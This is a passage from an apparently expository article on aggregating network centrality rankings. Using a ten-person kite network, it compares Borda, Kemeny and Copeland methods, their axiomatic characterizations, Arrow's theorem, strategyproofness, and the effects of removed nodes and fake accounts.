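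On the kite, though, the gap in rank reflects a real difference, since Ike alone connects Jane to the others, while Carol has just one extra link and a slightly shorter average distance. The majority for Carol also depends on the choice of measures, and could easily have favoured Ike if we had chosen two measures of brokerage and one of reach. Borda's answer seems better to me for an analyst who cares about both reach and control, and Kemeny's for one who treats each measure as a separate verdict and distrusts the size of the gaps.

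### When the majorities form a cycle

Consider three rankings of three nodes:

- x, y, z
- y, z, x
- z, x, y

Two of the three rankings put x above y, two put y above z, and two put z above x. This is a majority cycle, so no ordering can satisfy all three majorities.

Each of the three pairs adds at least 1 to an ordering's total distance, and each majority the ordering overrides adds 1 more. Every ordering must override at least one majority. The orderings xyz, yzx and zxy override one each, so their total distance is 4. The other three, xzy, yxz and zyx, override two each, so their total is 5. The three Kemeny rankings are therefore the three inputs. Borda gives all three nodes the same score, because each node comes first in one input, second in another and last in the third.

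The symmetry disappears if the margins differ. Suppose four rankings are xyz, two are yzx and three are zxy. The majorities still form a cycle, but x now leads y by 5, y leads z by 3, and z leads x by only 1. Reversing the arrow with the smallest margin, from z to x, breaks the cycle and gives xyz as the only Kemeny ranking, with a total distance of 10. Borda also puts x first, but it ties y with z, even though six of the nine rankings place y above z.

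### How to charge for ties

So far we have counted only pairs in opposite order, which works as long as the combined ranking has no ties. If ties are allowed, the rule fails, because a ranking that ties all the nodes is at distance zero from every other ranking.

Kemeny's own distance adds 2 for each pair that the two rankings put in opposite order, 1 for each pair tied in only one ranking, and 0 otherwise. This is twice the half-point version of the Kendall distance described earlier. Kemeny derived it from five conditions, which Can and Storcken (2013) reduce to four in *A re-characterization of the Kemeny distance*.

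The case of two nodes, a and b, shows where the penalties come from. A tie lies between "a above b" and "b above a", and one condition requires the distance between these two orders to equal the sum of their distances from the tie. Another requires distances to stay the same when the nodes are renamed, so the tie must be equally far from both orders. A third sets the smallest positive distance to 1. The tie is therefore at distance 1 from each order, and the two orders are at distance 2 from each other. The remaining condition contains the usual requirements for a distance, such as being the same in both directions.

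These penalties determine when the combined ranking should tie a pair. Suppose $p$ inputs put $a$ above $b$, $q$ put $b$ above $a$, and $t$ tie them. The total penalty is $2q + t$ for putting $a$ above $b$, $2p + t$ for the reverse, and $p + q$ for tying them. Tying has the smallest penalty when $t > |p - q|$. This is equivalent to the condition Romano, Coraggio and colleagues (2026) give in *Kemeny median rankings with ties under constraints on the buckets*.

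All four of the kite's undecided pairs meet this condition. In three of them, the two nodes tie on every measure. The fourth pair, Diane and Heather, has one vote each way and one tie, so tying them adds 2 to the total disagreement and separating them adds 3. For every other pair, one of the strict orders gives the least disagreement. If we allow ties, the kite therefore has a single best ranking instead of 16, with the same six levels as before.

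That ranking is the closeness ranking. When a tie counts as half a point, the distance from degree to closeness plus the distance from closeness to betweenness equals the distance from degree to betweenness. No ranking can have a smaller total distance to those two, and closeness is also at distance zero from itself. An analyst who combined the three measures this way would have got the same ranking by calculating closeness alone. This means that closeness is a compromise between the other two measures on this network, not that it is the best measure of influence.

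Allowing ties does not help with the three-node cycle. In Kemeny's units, each of the three best strict orderings has a total distance of 8 from the input rankings, while every ranking that ties two or all three nodes has a total distance of 9. Romano and colleagues show that when the input rankings are all strict, at least one of the best combined rankings is also strict, even if we allow ties. If 51 rankings put $a$ above $b$ and 49 put $b$ above $a$, the Kemeny method does not tie them, so a tie in the combined ranking is a poor guide to which pairs were close.

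When an input lists only its top 100 nodes, we could again treat the unlisted nodes as tied for last place, or treat them as not compared with each other. Romano and colleagues show that both choices give the same Kemeny ranking if the combined ranking can't contain ties. If it can, treating unlisted nodes as tied favours rankings that tie the nodes that few inputs list, regardless of how those few inputs order them.

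### What to report when several orderings are best

The kite's 16 orderings are easy to describe, but other profiles can have far more. In *Ordinal measurement, preference aggregation and interlaboratory comparisons*, Muravyov (2013) counted the Kemeny rankings of 3,600 randomly generated profiles, each with 4 to 15 rankings of 10, 15 or 20 items. Most profiles had between 2 and 100 Kemeny rankings. About 5 percent had close to a million or more, and the largest count was 11,279,826, for a profile of four rankings of 20 items. Random rankings agree much less than centrality measures usually do, so these figures probably overstate the problem for networks.

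Several best orderings can also arise without a cycle when an even number of input rankings splits equally on a pair, leaving its order open. One of Muravyov's profiles, with four input rankings, had no conflict among its majorities but still had 447,614 Kemeny rankings. If the number of input rankings is odd and none contains ties, every pair has a majority, so only cycles can produce several best orderings.

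When the Kemeny method combines only two strict rankings, any ordering that preserves the order of every pair they agree on is optimal, because each pair they disagree on adds 1 to the total disagreement whichever way it is ordered. If one ranking is the reverse of the other, every possible ordering is a Kemeny ranking, as De, Mittal and colleagues (2023) note in *Parameterized Aspects of Distinct Kemeny Rank Aggregation*. Using the method on two centrality measures therefore reveals little beyond where they agree.

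Software that returns one ordering doesn't show that others may be equally good. On the kite, it might put Diane above Heather only because her name comes first in the alphabet. De and colleagues instead let the user request a chosen number of different Kemeny rankings, and their algorithms take about as long as comparable ones that find a single ranking. The user can then choose between the rankings on other grounds, such as which nodes are cheapest to protect. But ten orderings out of a million may be almost identical. *Diversity in Kemeny Rank Aggregation* (2021) presents an algorithm that looks for optimal or nearly optimal orderings that differ from each other as much as possible.

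For most purposes, it seems more useful to report which pairs have the same order in every Kemeny ranking. Madarasi calls this necessary precedence. On the kite, 41 of the 45 pairs have a necessary order. In the symmetric three-node cycle, no pair has one, so an analyst should not claim that any of the three nodes outranks another.

It also helps to explain why a pair is undecided. No measure based only on the links could separate Fernando and Garth, but choosing different measures could easily settle the order of Diane and Heather.

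### Copeland's method

Copeland's method, mentioned earlier with the nodes as voters, can also combine centrality rankings. It sorts the nodes by their majority wins minus their losses, so it doesn't need to search for the best ordering. Dwork and colleagues trace the idea to a 1951 suggestion by Copeland.

On the kite, Fernando and Garth score 8 each, Diane and Heather 4, Andre and Beverly 0, Carol and Ed −4, Ike −7 and Jane −9. These scores put the nodes in the same levels as the Kemeny ranking with ties. If every pair has a majority and there are no cycles, the two methods agree, because the top node beats all the others, the second beats all but the top node, and so on.

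The method takes much less computation than Kemeny's, but it still has to compare pairs of nodes, and a network with a million nodes has about 500 billion pairs. Borda avoids these comparisons because it needs only each node's position in each ranking.

Copeland's method also ignores the size of the majorities. In the example with nine rankings, x leads y by 5 and z leads x by 1, but each counts as one win. All three nodes have one win and one loss, so Copeland's method ties them, although the margins clearly favor xyz under the Kemeny method.

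## Which properties single out Borda and Kemeny?

Borda, Kemeny and Copeland all use the same majority margins but can order the same nodes differently. Social choice theorists, who study voting rules mathematically, compare such methods by writing down conditions that a good method should meet, called axioms, and working out which methods meet them. Sometimes only one method meets every axiom on a list, and a theorem that proves this is called a characterization of the method.

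For a profile $R$, let $f(R)$ be the set of strict orderings that a method rates best. On the kite, this set has 16 members for Kemeny and 8 for Borda, because Borda leaves three pairs tied. The characterizations below assume input rankings without ties, so they don't strictly apply to the kite, though it can still illustrate them.

### The axioms, with measures as the voters

An aggregation rule treats measures equally if its result depends only on how often each ranking occurs, not on which measure produced it. Voting theorists call this property anonymity. In symbols, $f(r_{\sigma(1)}, \dots, r_{\sigma(m)}) = f(r_1, \dots, r_m)$ for every permutation $\sigma$ of the inputs.

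Equal treatment of nodes, or neutrality, means that renaming the nodes changes only the names in the result: $f(\tau R) = \tau f(R)$ for every renaming $\tau$. This rules out alphabetical tie-breaking. Since Fernando and Garth tie on every measure, a neutral method that returns an ordering with Fernando above Garth must also return one with Garth above Fernando.

Unanimity requires that if every input puts $a$ above $b$, so does every ordering in $f(R)$. Fernando has a higher degree, closeness and betweenness than Andre, so he must rank above Andre.

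Monotonicity concerns how the combined ordering responds when a node rises in one of the inputs. The mild version requires a node in first place to stay there. Nitzan and Rubinstein (1981), in *A further characterization of Borda ranking method*, use a stronger version. If $a$ is tied with or above $b$ in the combined ordering, and one input then moves $a$ above some third node $c$, then $a$ must end up strictly above $b$. With measures as the voters, this means that overtaking any node on any measure is enough to break a tie in the rising node's favor.

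Reinforcement concerns two separate groups of measures, such as measures of reach and measures of brokerage. If both groups yield the same ordering, pooling them must yield it too. Writing $R + R'$ for the pooled profile,

$$f(R) \cap f(R') \neq \emptyset \;\Rightarrow\; f(R + R') = f(R) \cap f(R').$$

A Condorcet winner is a node that beats every other node by a majority of the inputs. The Condorcet condition requires such a node to be ranked first. Young and Levenglick (1977), in *A Consistent Extension of Condorcet's Election Principle*, extend the condition to whole rankings. If a majority puts $a$ above $b$, no ordering in $f(R)$ may have $b$ directly above $a$. If $a$ and $b$ tie and are adjacent in an ordering in $f(R)$, swapping them must give another ordering in $f(R)$.

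| Axiom | Borda | Kemeny | Copeland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal treatment of measures | yes | yes | yes |
| Equal treatment of nodes | yes | yes | yes |
| Unanimity | yes | yes | yes |
| Monotonicity, mild | yes | yes | yes |
| Monotonicity, demanding | yes | no | no |
| Reinforcement for rankings | yes | yes | no |
| Reinforcement for winners | yes | no | no |
| Condorcet winner comes first | no | yes | yes |
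| Condorcet condition for rankings | no | yes | no |

These examples show the failures, apart from reinforcement for winners, which needs a longer argument:

- Suppose Heather rose above Andre and Beverly on degree. She would also pass Carol and Ed, with whom she ties on degree, so her Borda score would go from 10 to 16 and overtake Diane's 14. Kemeny and Copeland leave her tied with Diane before and after, because she already had a majority over all four people she passed.
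- Take the earlier profile with four rankings xyz, two yzx and three zxy. Copeland ties all three nodes, so it accepts all six orderings. If we add one ranking xzy, reinforcement requires the result xzy. Copeland returns xyz, because the new ranking cancels z's narrow lead over x.
- With three rankings xyz and two yzx, x beats both other nodes by 3 to 2, but Borda puts y first with 7 points to x's 6.
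- On the kite, Borda puts Ike directly above Carol, although two of the three measures favour Carol. In the symmetric cycle of xyz, yzx and zxy, Copeland accepts yxz, which has y directly above x although x beats y.

### Why only Borda

A choice rule returns only the winning node or nodes. In 1974 the mathematician Peyton Young proved that Borda is the only choice rule that satisfies neutrality, reinforcement, faithfulness and cancellation. Faithfulness means that if there is only one input ranking, its top node wins. Cancellation means that if every majority margin is zero, all the nodes tie.

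The proof first shows that the choice can depend only on the margins. Suppose $R$ and $R'$ have the same margins, and let $S$ be a profile with the opposite margins. All margins in $R' + S$ are zero, so the rule chooses every node there, and pooling $R' + S$ with $R$ leaves the choice from $R$ unchanged. In the same way, pooling $R + S$ with $R'$ leaves the choice from $R'$ unchanged. Both pools equal $R + R' + S$, so $R$ and $R'$ must give the same choice.

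It remains to show that the choice depends only on each node's total margin, which is its Borda score. If a majority cycle runs once through all the nodes with equal margins, moving every name one place along it leaves the margins unchanged, so neutrality forces a tie among all the nodes. By reinforcement, adding such a cycle to a profile can't change the winner. We can turn any set of margins into any other with the same Borda scores by adding and removing such cycles, so the choice can depend only on the scores. Faithfulness ensures that a high score is better than a low one.

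Nitzan and Rubinstein proved a similar theorem for rules that return a whole ranking, possibly with ties. Borda is the only such rule that satisfies neutrality, reinforcement, cancellation and their demanding version of monotonicity, which replaces faithfulness. Their reinforcement axiom applies to each pair of nodes separately. If the rule puts $a$ above $b$ for each of two groups of rankings, it must also do so for the groups combined, however it orders the other nodes. This is much stronger than the version of reinforcement for whole rankings.

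They also allow inputs that are not rankings. An input can be any list of paired comparisons, including one where $a$ beats $b$, $b$ beats $c$ and $c$ beats $a$, as happens in sports tournaments. The proof first shows that in a single input, the node with more wins must rank higher. If $a$ has at least as many wins as $b$ over the whole profile, they redistribute the comparisons among the inputs, without changing any margin, until $a$ has at least as many wins as $b$ in each one. Reinforcement then implies that $a$ ranks level with $b or above it overall. The redistribution can create inputs with cycles, so this proof doesn't by itself cover profiles of centrality rankings, which have no cycles.

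Nitzan and Rubinstein show that each axiom is needed. Without reinforcement, for example, the other axioms would also allow a rule that ranks nodes by how many others they beat or tie by majority and uses Borda scores only to break ties. Maskin's *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition* instead characterizes Borda by weakening Arrow's condition on the influence of third nodes.

### Why only Kemeny

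Young and Levenglick proved that Kemeny is the only method returning rankings that satisfies neutrality, reinforcement and their Condorcet condition for rankings.

It is easy to see why Kemeny satisfies reinforcement. The total Kendall distance for a pooled profile is the sum of the totals for the two groups:

$$K_{R+R'}(\pi) = K_R(\pi) + K_{R'}(\pi).$$

An ordering that minimizes both terms also minimizes their sum. Any other ordering does worse on at least one term, so it can't be among the best for the pooled profile.

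The proof that no other method qualifies also begins by showing that only margins matter, since the Condorcet condition makes all orderings equally good when every margin is zero. It then treats a majority cycle differently from the argument for Borda. In the cycle formed by the rankings xyz, yzx and zxy, a neutral choice rule must tie the three nodes. A neutral method that returns rankings can instead return the set {xyz, yzx, zxy}, because moving every name one place along the cycle leaves that set unchanged. The Condorcet condition rules out the other three orderings because each places a node directly above one that beats it.

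With three nodes, any margins for which xyz is a Kemeny ranking are a combination of five simple patterns, including this cycle. Young and Levenglick show that the axioms imply Kemeny's answer on each pattern, and reinforcement extends this to their combinations. For more nodes, they use a geometric argument in which the margins that make a given ordering best form a convex region, and the axioms place the boundaries between neighbouring regions exactly where Kemeny's rule does.

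Borda therefore ignores cycles, while Kemeny uses them as evidence about the order. For the single ranking xzy, both methods return xzy. If each of the three cyclic rankings (xyz, yzx and zxy) is then added twice, Borda still returns xzy, but Kemeny returns a tie between xyz and zxy, because xzy overrides two majorities and each of these overrides only one.

### Why a rule for winners cannot do the same

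Young and Levenglick also proved that a choice rule cannot satisfy both reinforcement and the Condorcet condition once there are three or more candidates. Nine rankings are enough to show the conflict:

- The first group contains xyz, yzx and zxy, each twice. The majorities form a cycle, so there is no Condorcet winner. Suppose the rule chooses x, alone or in a tie.
- The second group contains xzy twice and zxy once. Here x beats both other nodes, so the rule must choose x alone.

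Reinforcement requires x to win when we pool the groups. But in the pooled rankings z beats both x and y by 5 to 4, so the Condorcet condition requires z to win. If the rule had chosen y or z from the first group, we could rename the nodes in the second group to get the same conflict.

Kemeny returns zxy for the nine rankings. This doesn't violate reinforcement for rankings, which applies only when the two groups have a best complete ordering in common. The second group's only Kemeny ranking is xzy, which is not among the three best for the first group. Lahaie and Shah, in *Neutrality and Geometry of Mean Voting*, therefore describe reinforcement as significantly weaker for rankings than for winners.

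An analyst who needs only the most important node therefore has less reason to choose Kemeny. Kemeny can rank the same node first for each of two sets of measures, yet rank another node first when the sets are pooled. Reinforcement is a reasonable demand for someone who wants the whole order, but it will rarely apply directly, because two sets of measures are unlikely to produce the same ordering of a thousand nodes. The axiom matters in the proofs because it must hold for every possible profile.

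### One family that contains both

Lederer's *Bivariate Scoring Rules* (2024) characterizes a family of rules that includes Kemeny, Borda and all other positional scoring rules. Suppose an input ranking has $a$ in position $\ell$ and $b$ further down, in position $k$. A candidate ordering gains $s(\ell, k)$ points if it also puts $a$ above $b$, and loses as many if it puts $b$ above $a$. The ordering with the most points over all pairs and inputs wins.

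For Kemeny, $s(\ell,k)$ is always 1. For Borda it is $k - \ell$, the number of places between the two nodes, and for a positional rule with points $w_1, \dots, w_N$ it is $w_\ell - w_k$. One of Lederer's examples has three rankings abcd, two bcda and two cdab. Kemeny orders the nodes abcd, while Borda orders them cbad. Five of the seven rankings put a above b, but only by one place each, while the other two put b above a by three places each, so b beats a by 6 to 5 under Borda.

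Lederer proves that these are the only methods that satisfy six axioms. Four are anonymity, neutrality, reinforcement and a mild form of faithfulness. The fifth, continuity, requires that enough copies of one profile outweigh any other profile. The sixth, local agenda consistency, requires that any run of neighbouring nodes in a best ordering is also in a best order when those nodes are ranked alone. Otherwise, rearranging the run would improve the whole ordering. Positional rules and Kemeny each satisfy one further condition about what happens when the set of nodes changes.

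Continuity seems the easiest of the six properties to give up. Without it, an analyst can use one method and break ties among its best orderings with another. On the kite, Kemeny followed by Borda would put Diane above Heather and keep Carol and Ed above Ike.

Kemeny can also be singled out without reinforcement. Can, Pourpouneh and Storcken (2022) prove in *An axiomatic re-characterization of the Kemeny rule* that it is the only rule that is unbiased, monotone, strongly tie-breaking, strongly gradual and weighed tournamental, and that none of these five conditions follows from the rest. The conditions closely resemble those for Slater's rule, which counts the majorities an ordering overrides but ignores their size. Can, Pourpouneh and Storcken (2021) show in *An axiomatic characterization of the Slater rule* that Slater's rule is the only one that is unbiased, monotone, tournamental, tie-breaking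 and gradual.

### Should all measures count equally?

Fairness requires an election to treat voters equally, because each has a claim to an equal say. Centrality measures have no such claim, so the best argument for giving them equal weight is that the analyst has no reason to trust one more than another.

The analyst often does have a reason. Eigenvector centrality ranks the people in the kite almost exactly as degree does. If we add it as a fourth measure with an equal vote, Ike drops from above Carol and Ed to below them, with a Borda score of −18 to their −16. Under Kemeny, Diane rises to joint first with Fernando and Garth. Neither change reflects much new information about the network, since we have almost counted degree twice.

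Young and Levenglick's axioms imply equal treatment of measures without assuming it, so an analyst who rejects equal treatment must also reject one of the axioms. The one to reject is the Condorcet condition. If degree puts $a$ above $b$ and betweenness puts $b$ above $a$, the margin is zero, and under this condition the two rankings cancel. Someone who trusts betweenness more would put $b$ first. Cancellation plays the same role in the theorems about Borda.

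Equal treatment therefore seems a poor general requirement for centrality measures. It is still sensible to require the weaker condition that two inputs with the same weight be interchangeable, so that the order of the columns in a spreadsheet makes no difference. Both formulas work with weights, but these theorems don't determine what the weights should be.

### When the rankings come from people

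Rankings supplied by people, unlike those computed from degree or betweenness, can be misreported to change the result. For example, if members of an organization rank their colleagues by influence, some may try to raise a friend or lower a rival.

Lederer (2026), in *The Impossibility of Strategyproof Rank Aggregation*, studies methods that return exactly one strict ordering, using a fixed rule to break ties. Such a method is strategyproof if no judge can bring the result closer to their true ranking, in Kendall distance, by submitting a different one. If $R'$ differs from $R$ only in the ranking from judge $i$, whose true ranking is $r_i$, this means

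$$d(r_i, f(R)) \leq d(r_i, f(R')).$$

The main theorem is that no method satisfies strategyproofness, anonymity and unanimity together when there are either five or more nodes and an even number of judges, or four nodes and a number of judges divisible by four. Each axiom is necessary. Always returning the same ordering is strategyproof but violates unanimity, and always copying one judge is strategyproof but violates anonymity.

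Lederer proved the two smallest cases by computer. For five nodes and two judges there are 14,400 profiles. A program encoded the axioms as a logical formula with about 59 million clauses, and a solver showed in under a minute that no rule satisfies them all. Adding nodes at the bottom of every ranking, or copying every judge the same number of times, extends the result to the larger cases. The proof assistant Isabelle has checked the whole argument.

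The theorem does not cover every case. With three nodes, Kemeny is strategyproof if ties are broken suitably. With four nodes and three or five judges, a computer search found methods that satisfy all the axioms. For five or more nodes and an odd number of judges, Lederer's result requires a stronger form of unanimity: the method must rank one node above another whenever all but one of the judges do. With three judges, that means following every two-to-one majority, which is already impossible when the majorities form a cycle.

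Kemeny returns the majority order whenever the majorities form a complete ranking. A separate theorem shows that no method with this property is strategyproof with four nodes and at least three judges. Lederer illustrates this with five judges who submit abcd, cdab, dbac, bcda and adcb. Kemeny returns dabc, which is at distance 4 from the fourth judge's true ranking, bcda. If that judge submits cbda instead, Kemeny can return cdab, which is at distance 3.

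That manipulation could backfire. The false ranking creates a three-way tie between cdab, dacb and acdb, and it helps the judge only if the tie-break selects cdab. The other two are at distance 5 from the judge's true ranking, so alphabetical tie-breaking, which selects acdb, would leave the judge worse off. The judge would also need to know the other four judges' rankings.

Lederer measures how much a judge can gain by lying as the largest factor by which a lie can increase the number of node pairs that the result orders as the judge does. For Borda and every other positional rule with at least three nodes, the factor is unbounded, because a judge who disagrees with the result on every pair can sometimes gain by lying. For Kemeny with ten nodes, it is between 35 and 45. It is 8 for a method that sorts nodes by the worst position any judge gives them, but that method lets one hostile judge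 push a node to the bottom. These factors describe worst cases, so they don't measure how often lying would help.

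## Can a third node change the order of two others?

Suppose Andre and Beverly turn out to be ineligible, so we remove them from the kite's three rankings but leave everyone else's degree, closeness and betweenness unchanged. The other eight people should keep their order, and they do under Kemeny but not under Borda.

| Node | Borda score among ten | Borda score among eight |
|---|---|---|
| Fernando, Garth (each) | 20 | 14 |
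| Diane | 14 | 8 |
| Heather | 10 | 8 |
| Ike | −11 | −9 |
| Carol, Ed (each) | −14 | −8 |
| Jane | −25 | −19 |

Carol and Ed move above Ike, and Diane loses her lead over Heather.

In a strict ranking, a node leads a lower one by two points, plus two more for every node between them. Andre and Beverly rank above both Ike and Carol on degree and closeness, so removing them from those lists raises both scores equally. On betweenness they rank below Ike and above Carol, so each adds two points to Ike's lead. Without them, his overall lead of 3 over Carol becomes a deficit of 1.

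*Optimal Group Decisions* (Young, 1994) recounts that Condorcet made this objection to Borda's method in the 1780s. In Condorcet's example, 81 voters rank Peter, Paul and Jack. Peter beats Paul by 41 votes to 40 and beats Jack easily, but Borda's method puts Paul first because ten voters rank them Paul, Jack, Peter and only one ranks them Peter, Jack, Paul. Every positional scoring rule that gives more points for first place than for second also puts Paul ahead of Peter, even if the steps between positions are unequal, because Paul has more first places, fewer second places and the same number of last places.

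### Arrow's theorem

Condorcet's complaint anticipated a condition now called independence of irrelevant alternatives, or independence for short. It requires the combined order of $a$ and $b$ to depend only on how each input orders those two nodes. If $R|_{ab}$ is the profile $R$ with every node except $a$ and $b$ deleted, then for any two profiles $R$ and $R'$ of the same nodes,

$$R|_{ab} = R'|_{ab} \;\Rightarrow\; f(R)|_{ab} = f(R')|_{ab}.$$

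This compares two profiles of the same nodes, whereas we shortened the lists. The difference doesn't matter for Borda, because a node at the bottom of every list adds the same number of points to every other node. Moving Andre and Beverly to the bottom of all three lists would also put Carol above Ike.

In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that independence conflicts with some very mild requirements. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, restate the theorem for benchmarks, where performance metrics rank AI models. With at least three nodes and at least two input rankings, no method can do all of the following:

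- accept every possible profile
- always return a ranking, possibly with ties
- put $a$ above $b$ whenever every input does
- satisfy independence
- avoid having a dictator, meaning one input whose strict preferences the combined ranking always follows.

The proof shows that the other conditions create a dictator. *Three brief proofs of Arrow's Impossibility Theorem* begins with a node $b$ that every input places at the very top or bottom. The combined ranking must then also place $b$ at the very top or bottom. Otherwise, some node $a$ would be level with or above $b$, and some other node $c$ would be level with or below it. We could move $c$ above $a$ in every input without changing any comparison with $b$. By independence, $a$ would still be level with or above $b$, and $b$ would still be level with or above $c$, so $c$ could not be above $a$. But every input now puts $c$ above $a$, so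 the combined ranking must too, which is a contradiction.

Next, put $b$ at the bottom of every input, then move it to the top of one input at a time. In the combined ranking, $b$ starts at the bottom and ends at the top, and it can't stop in between, so it must jump from bottom to top when we change one particular input, say degree.

The degree ranking determines the combined order of any two nodes other than $b$. Suppose it puts $a$ above $c$. We place $b$ between them in the degree ranking, at the top of the inputs we changed before degree, and at the bottom of the rest. Every input now orders $a$ and $b$ as it did just before the jump, so the combined ranking puts $a$ above $b$. Every input orders $b$ and $c$ as it did just after the jump, so the combined ranking puts $b$ above $c$. It therefore puts $a$ above $c$, however the other inputs order $a$ and $c$. By independence, this holds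 wherever $b$ is. Repeating the argument with another node in place of $b$ extends the result to pairs that include $b$.

### Which condition to give up

Borda, Kemeny and Copeland all violate independence. Ranking by degree alone satisfies it, but makes degree the dictator. Comparing each pair of nodes by majority also satisfies it. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) notes that adding or removing other models cannot affect a majority comparison between two models. But majorities can form a cycle, which doesn't give a ranking.

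One can also stop requiring a method to work for every profile. Gordienko and colleagues look for patterns that rule out cycles. In one such pattern, the models can be placed in a single order, shared by all the metrics, so that each metric ranks models lower the further they are on either side from its top-ranked model. The researchers compared small sets of models by accuracy, speed and length of output in each of 57 exam subjects. The majorities gave a complete ranking in 3,825 of 4,731 cases, including many without any of the patterns they tested for.

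Arrow's theorem doesn't cover methods that use the centrality values. The geometric mean that Oliva and colleagues applied to London's stations scores each node only on its own values, so a third node can't affect the order of two others. A plain sum has the same property if the scales are fixed in advance, but not if each centrality is divided by its highest value on the list. On the kite, that scaling put Heather ahead of Fernando by 2.433 to 2.429. Without Diane on the list, the highest degree falls from 6 to 5, and Fernando leads Heather by 2.595 to 2.533.

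### The weaker independence that Kemeny satisfies

On the kite, deleting any group of nodes from the rankings leaves the Kemeny order of the others unchanged, because that order follows every majority. When the majorities form a cycle, no order can follow them all, and deleting one node can reverse two others. In the earlier profile of four rankings xyz, two yzx and three zxy, the Kemeny order is xyz. If we delete y, the Kemeny order puts z above x, because five of the nine rankings do.

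No ordering can satisfy all three majorities in a cycle, so any method that follows the majority when only two nodes remain will change the order of at least one pair when the third node is deleted. Cycles occur in real data. Gordienko and colleagues searched sets of three metrics for cycles among language models and found at least one in 51 of the 57 subjects.

Kemeny does satisfy a weaker condition, which Young calls local independence of irrelevant alternatives. It requires nodes in consecutive places in the combined ranking to keep their order when we remove all the others, so removing the top or bottom node leaves the rest in order. In the example, deleting x or z from xyz preserves the order of the remaining two nodes, but deleting y reverses x and z.

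Kemeny satisfies the condition because if a run of neighbouring nodes had a better order on its own, using that order would improve the whole ranking, as explained with Lederer's theorem.

Young gives an example with 100 voters and six options, three of them serious and three "red herrings" that lose to each serious option by a majority. With only the serious options, Borda orders them b, a, c. Adding the red herrings reverses this to c, a, b. Kemeny orders the serious options a, b, c in both cases and places the red herrings below them. Young also states that Kemeny is the only method that satisfies anonymity, neutrality, unanimity, reinforcement and local independence.

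Borda fails local independence on the kite, where Ike is directly above Carol but would rank below her if only the two of them were ranked. It does satisfy the similar-looking condition in Lederer's theorem, because that condition removes nodes only from the combined ranking, not from the input rankings. This suggests that an analyst who wants to rank only some of the nodes should calculate the Borda scores on the full list and then delete the unwanted names.

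### Do the nodes in between carry information?

Maskin argues that Arrow's condition is too strict, because the nodes between two others are evidence of how far apart they are. Suppose we know only the order of three nodes, and that before seeing it we had no reason to expect any one of them to have a higher value than another. If $u$ is the value behind the ranking, then

$$E\bigl[|u(a)-u(b)| \,\big|\, c \text{ between}\bigr] > E\bigl[|u(a)-u(b)| \,\big|\, c \text{ not between}\bigr].$$

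$a$ and $b$ have the highest and lowest of the three values when $c$ is between them, and two neighbouring values otherwise. If the three values are drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 1, the expected gap between $a$ and $b$ is 1/2 in the first case and 1/4 in the second.

Maskin's modified condition lets the nodes ranked between $a$ and $b$ affect their combined order, but only through how many there are. If each input keeps the same order of $a$ and $b$, and the same number of nodes between them, from one profile to another, their combined order must also stay the same. Borda satisfies this condition because one node's points lead over the other in each input depends only on that number.

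Kemeny can reverse two nodes even when every ranking keeps them in the same order, with the same number of nodes between them. Suppose y moves from the top to the bottom of the two yzx rankings in the earlier set of nine, making them zxy. Kemeny's ordering then changes from xyz to zxy, while Borda still places x above z.

Maskin proves that, among continuous methods that accept every profile of strict rankings, only Borda satisfies this condition together with anonymity, neutrality, a form of monotonicity and a weak version of reinforcement. The proof assumes a continuum of infinitely many voters. *Good election rules with more than three candidates are Borda* (2024) proves a version for finitely many. *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions* (Gendler, 2024) finds that with exactly three candidates, some other rules also satisfy the modified condition. Maskin expects the theorem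 to extend to inputs with ties, which centrality rankings usually have, but reports a proof only for three candidates.

Like Borda's own case for equal steps, this argument suits ballots better than centrality measures, because with centrality measures the analyst can see the actual gaps between scores. The number of nodes ranked between two others can be a poor guide to the gap in their scores. Before the division by 36, Heather's betweenness exceeds Fernando's by 5⅔, and Diane's exceeds Carol's by only 3⅔. Yet betweenness gives Heather just 3 more Borda points than Fernando, while it gives Diane 8 more than Carol, because Andre and Beverly rank between Diane and Carol.

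Still, the nodes ranked between Ike and Carol were a reasonable sign that Ike leads by a wide margin. His betweenness is 8 and Carol's is 0, and removing Andre and Beverly from the list doesn't change that. But Borda measures the gap by counting the nodes ranked between them, so it places Ike above Carol only when Andre and Beverly are on the list.

### Removing people from the network

So far we have taken Andre and Beverly off the lists but kept them in the network. If they leave the organization, we have to delete their links and recalculate the measures. Carol and Ed each lose a contact, which leaves them with two links, the same as Ike. For each of the three, the distances to the other seven people now add up to 15, so they also tie on closeness. Ike still has higher betweenness, so both methods rank him above Carol and Ed.

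| | Borda | Kemeny |
|---|---|---|
| All ten people | Ike above Carol | Carol above Ike |
| Andre and Beverly off the lists | Carol above Ike | Carol above Ike |
| Andre and Beverly out of the network | Ike above Carol | Ike above Carol |

The change in the last row doesn't violate independence, because the measures themselves now order Ike and Carol differently. The right kind of removal depends on the question. Someone who can't be chosen for a task but still talks to colleagues should come off the list only, while someone who has left should come out of the network.

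### Near-identical nodes and fake accounts

We saw earlier that near-identical nodes can make Borda exaggerate a small difference. They can also let one measure dominate the others. Suppose a central hub has 500 contacts who have no other links. They all have the lowest possible degree and betweenness, but their closeness may be fairly high, because the hub is close to everyone. They can then put 500 places between two other nodes on closeness and none on the other two measures, so closeness would largely decide the order of those two nodes. (Duplicated measures cause a different problem, since they add whole rankings to the profile.)

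Suppose $p$ inputs rank $a$ above $c$ and $c$ above $b$, while $q$ inputs rank $b$ above $c$ and $c$ above $a$. Adding $n$ copies of $c$ then adds $2n(p-q)$ points to $a$'s lead over $b$. If $p$ is larger than $q$, enough copies will put $a$ ahead, even if most inputs favour $b$.

Copies can also change a Kemeny ranking, but only when the majorities form a cycle or a pair is evenly split. If four identical nodes replace x in the nine rankings, keeping them all above z overrides z's majority of 1 over each copy, for a total of 4. Ranking z first, the copies next and y last overrides only y's majority of 3 over z, so z replaces x in first place.

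Fake accounts lengthen the list, and their links also change the measures. Suppose Jane creates two accounts that link only to her. Ike and Heather now lie on the paths from the new accounts to everyone in the cluster, and they are closer to these accounts than anyone in the cluster is. Under Kemeny, Heather moves to first place, ahead of Fernando and Garth, and Ike rises from next to last to a tie with Diane, above Andre and Beverly. The majorities still form no cycle, so the absence of a cycle does not protect the ranking from fake accounts.

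Taking the fake names off the lists afterwards doesn't undo this, because the other people's values already reflect the fake links. The analyst has to identify the fake accounts, delete them from the network and recalculate. The method treats fake and real accounts alike, and if Jane really had two new contacts, Heather and Ike would be more important as go-betweens. Missing or mistaken links cause a similar problem even when nobody is cheating.

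### How far added items move the others

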